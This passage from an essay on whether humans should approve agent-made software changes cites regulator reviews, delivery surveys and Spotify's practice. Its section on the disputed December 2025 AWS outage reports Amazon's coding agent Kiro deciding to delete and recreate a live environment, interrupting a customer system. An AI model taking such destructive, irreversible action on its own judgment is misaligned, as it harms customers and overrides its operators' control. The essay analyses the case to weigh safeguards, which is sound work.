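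There is similar evidence from UK finance, where the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Approval boards passed more than 90% of the major changes in the review, and at some firms the board had never rejected one, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021).

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because even a perfect board would have approved most of the changes it saw. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. But Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* quotes the regulator's finding that changes caused 24% of high-severity incidents. Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the review reports that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates, which is consistent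 with DORA's result on batch size.

Both studies predate today's agents. DORA's 2025 survey found that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery, and Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to the increasing number of changes in organisations with weak tests and slow feedback.

### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, an outage at AWS involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but the engineer didn't need it, and Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer.

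Amazon rejects this account. It says the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. It describes the interruption as brief and says it affected only Cost Explorer, its spending tracker for customers, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It calls the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

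The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can make a drastic choice that only a misconfigured role allows it to carry out. They suggest different remedies, though, and Amazon's explanation supports tighter permissions. If the role hadn't allowed deletion, Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment, even if nobody had read its plan.

Amazon added several safeguards afterwards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack points out that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

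If the peer reviews only the request for access, they might notice that a role is too broad, but only if they read its actual permissions, because the engineer's colleagues may have expected the same narrow role that Amazon did. They wouldn't see what the agent later did with the role. If the peer also sees each proposed action, they should notice a plan to delete a live environment, although most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Either kind of review would do little to catch a fault like the lender's, which doesn't show in the text of the change.

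A few months later, in March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). In one of them, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again turned to human review, adding extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes (Wharton, *Governing AI Agents*). A senior engineer might well know that the wiki was out of date, which an automatic test might not reveal.

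AI's role in that week's incidents is also disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI, and that its systems let an engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon's account supports limiting how widely a change can take effect, whether a person or an AI agent makes the error.

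### Limits or prior consent

Some engineers think people should decide what agents may do, measure the results and answer for them, rather than approve individual changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that line-by-line review can't keep up with four to ten times as much code and will turn into rubber-stamping. They want people to review designs, intentions and policies instead.

Spotify already works this way for routine maintenance. Its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026) reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, most of which went in without human involvement. Tests can check the result of many such changes, such as an update to a shared component, which makes them more like the alphabetised list of branch addresses than the lender's new weights.

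Spotify relies heavily on live experiments for changes that users notice, and Rydberg reports that the company rolls back 42% of the changes it tests this way because measurements get worse. Rydberg's team sells the testing software and so has a reason to stress the value of testing, but the figure suggests that many changes do harm even though they look good to the people who make them. To catch these changes before release, a reviewer would have had to predict the results of the experiments.

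However, a rollback may not give a refused loan applicant the same chance again, whereas a Spotify user who had a worse home screen for two weeks can get the old one back. People responsible for outcomes can also answer only for those that someone measures, and the lender has no record of what happens to applicants who borrow elsewhere.

The case for prior consent is stronger when nobody could detect the harm in time to reverse it, as with deletions and many refusals. Requiring consent doesn't make the approver better at finding faults, so the lender would still need the swap set, and preferably a week of shadow running, before asking for a signature. When harm is small and easy to reverse, a limit on what the agent can change is usually enough. For instance, the agent could reorder files in the review queue without asking, as long as no file waits longer than a day.

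The limits themselves also need prior approval, because an agent that could raise its own exposure from 1% to 100% would have no limit. This is why AWS puts changes to an agent's safety limits in its highest tier. For the two weights, the manager could approve a week of shadow running today and decide on refusals when the results are in.
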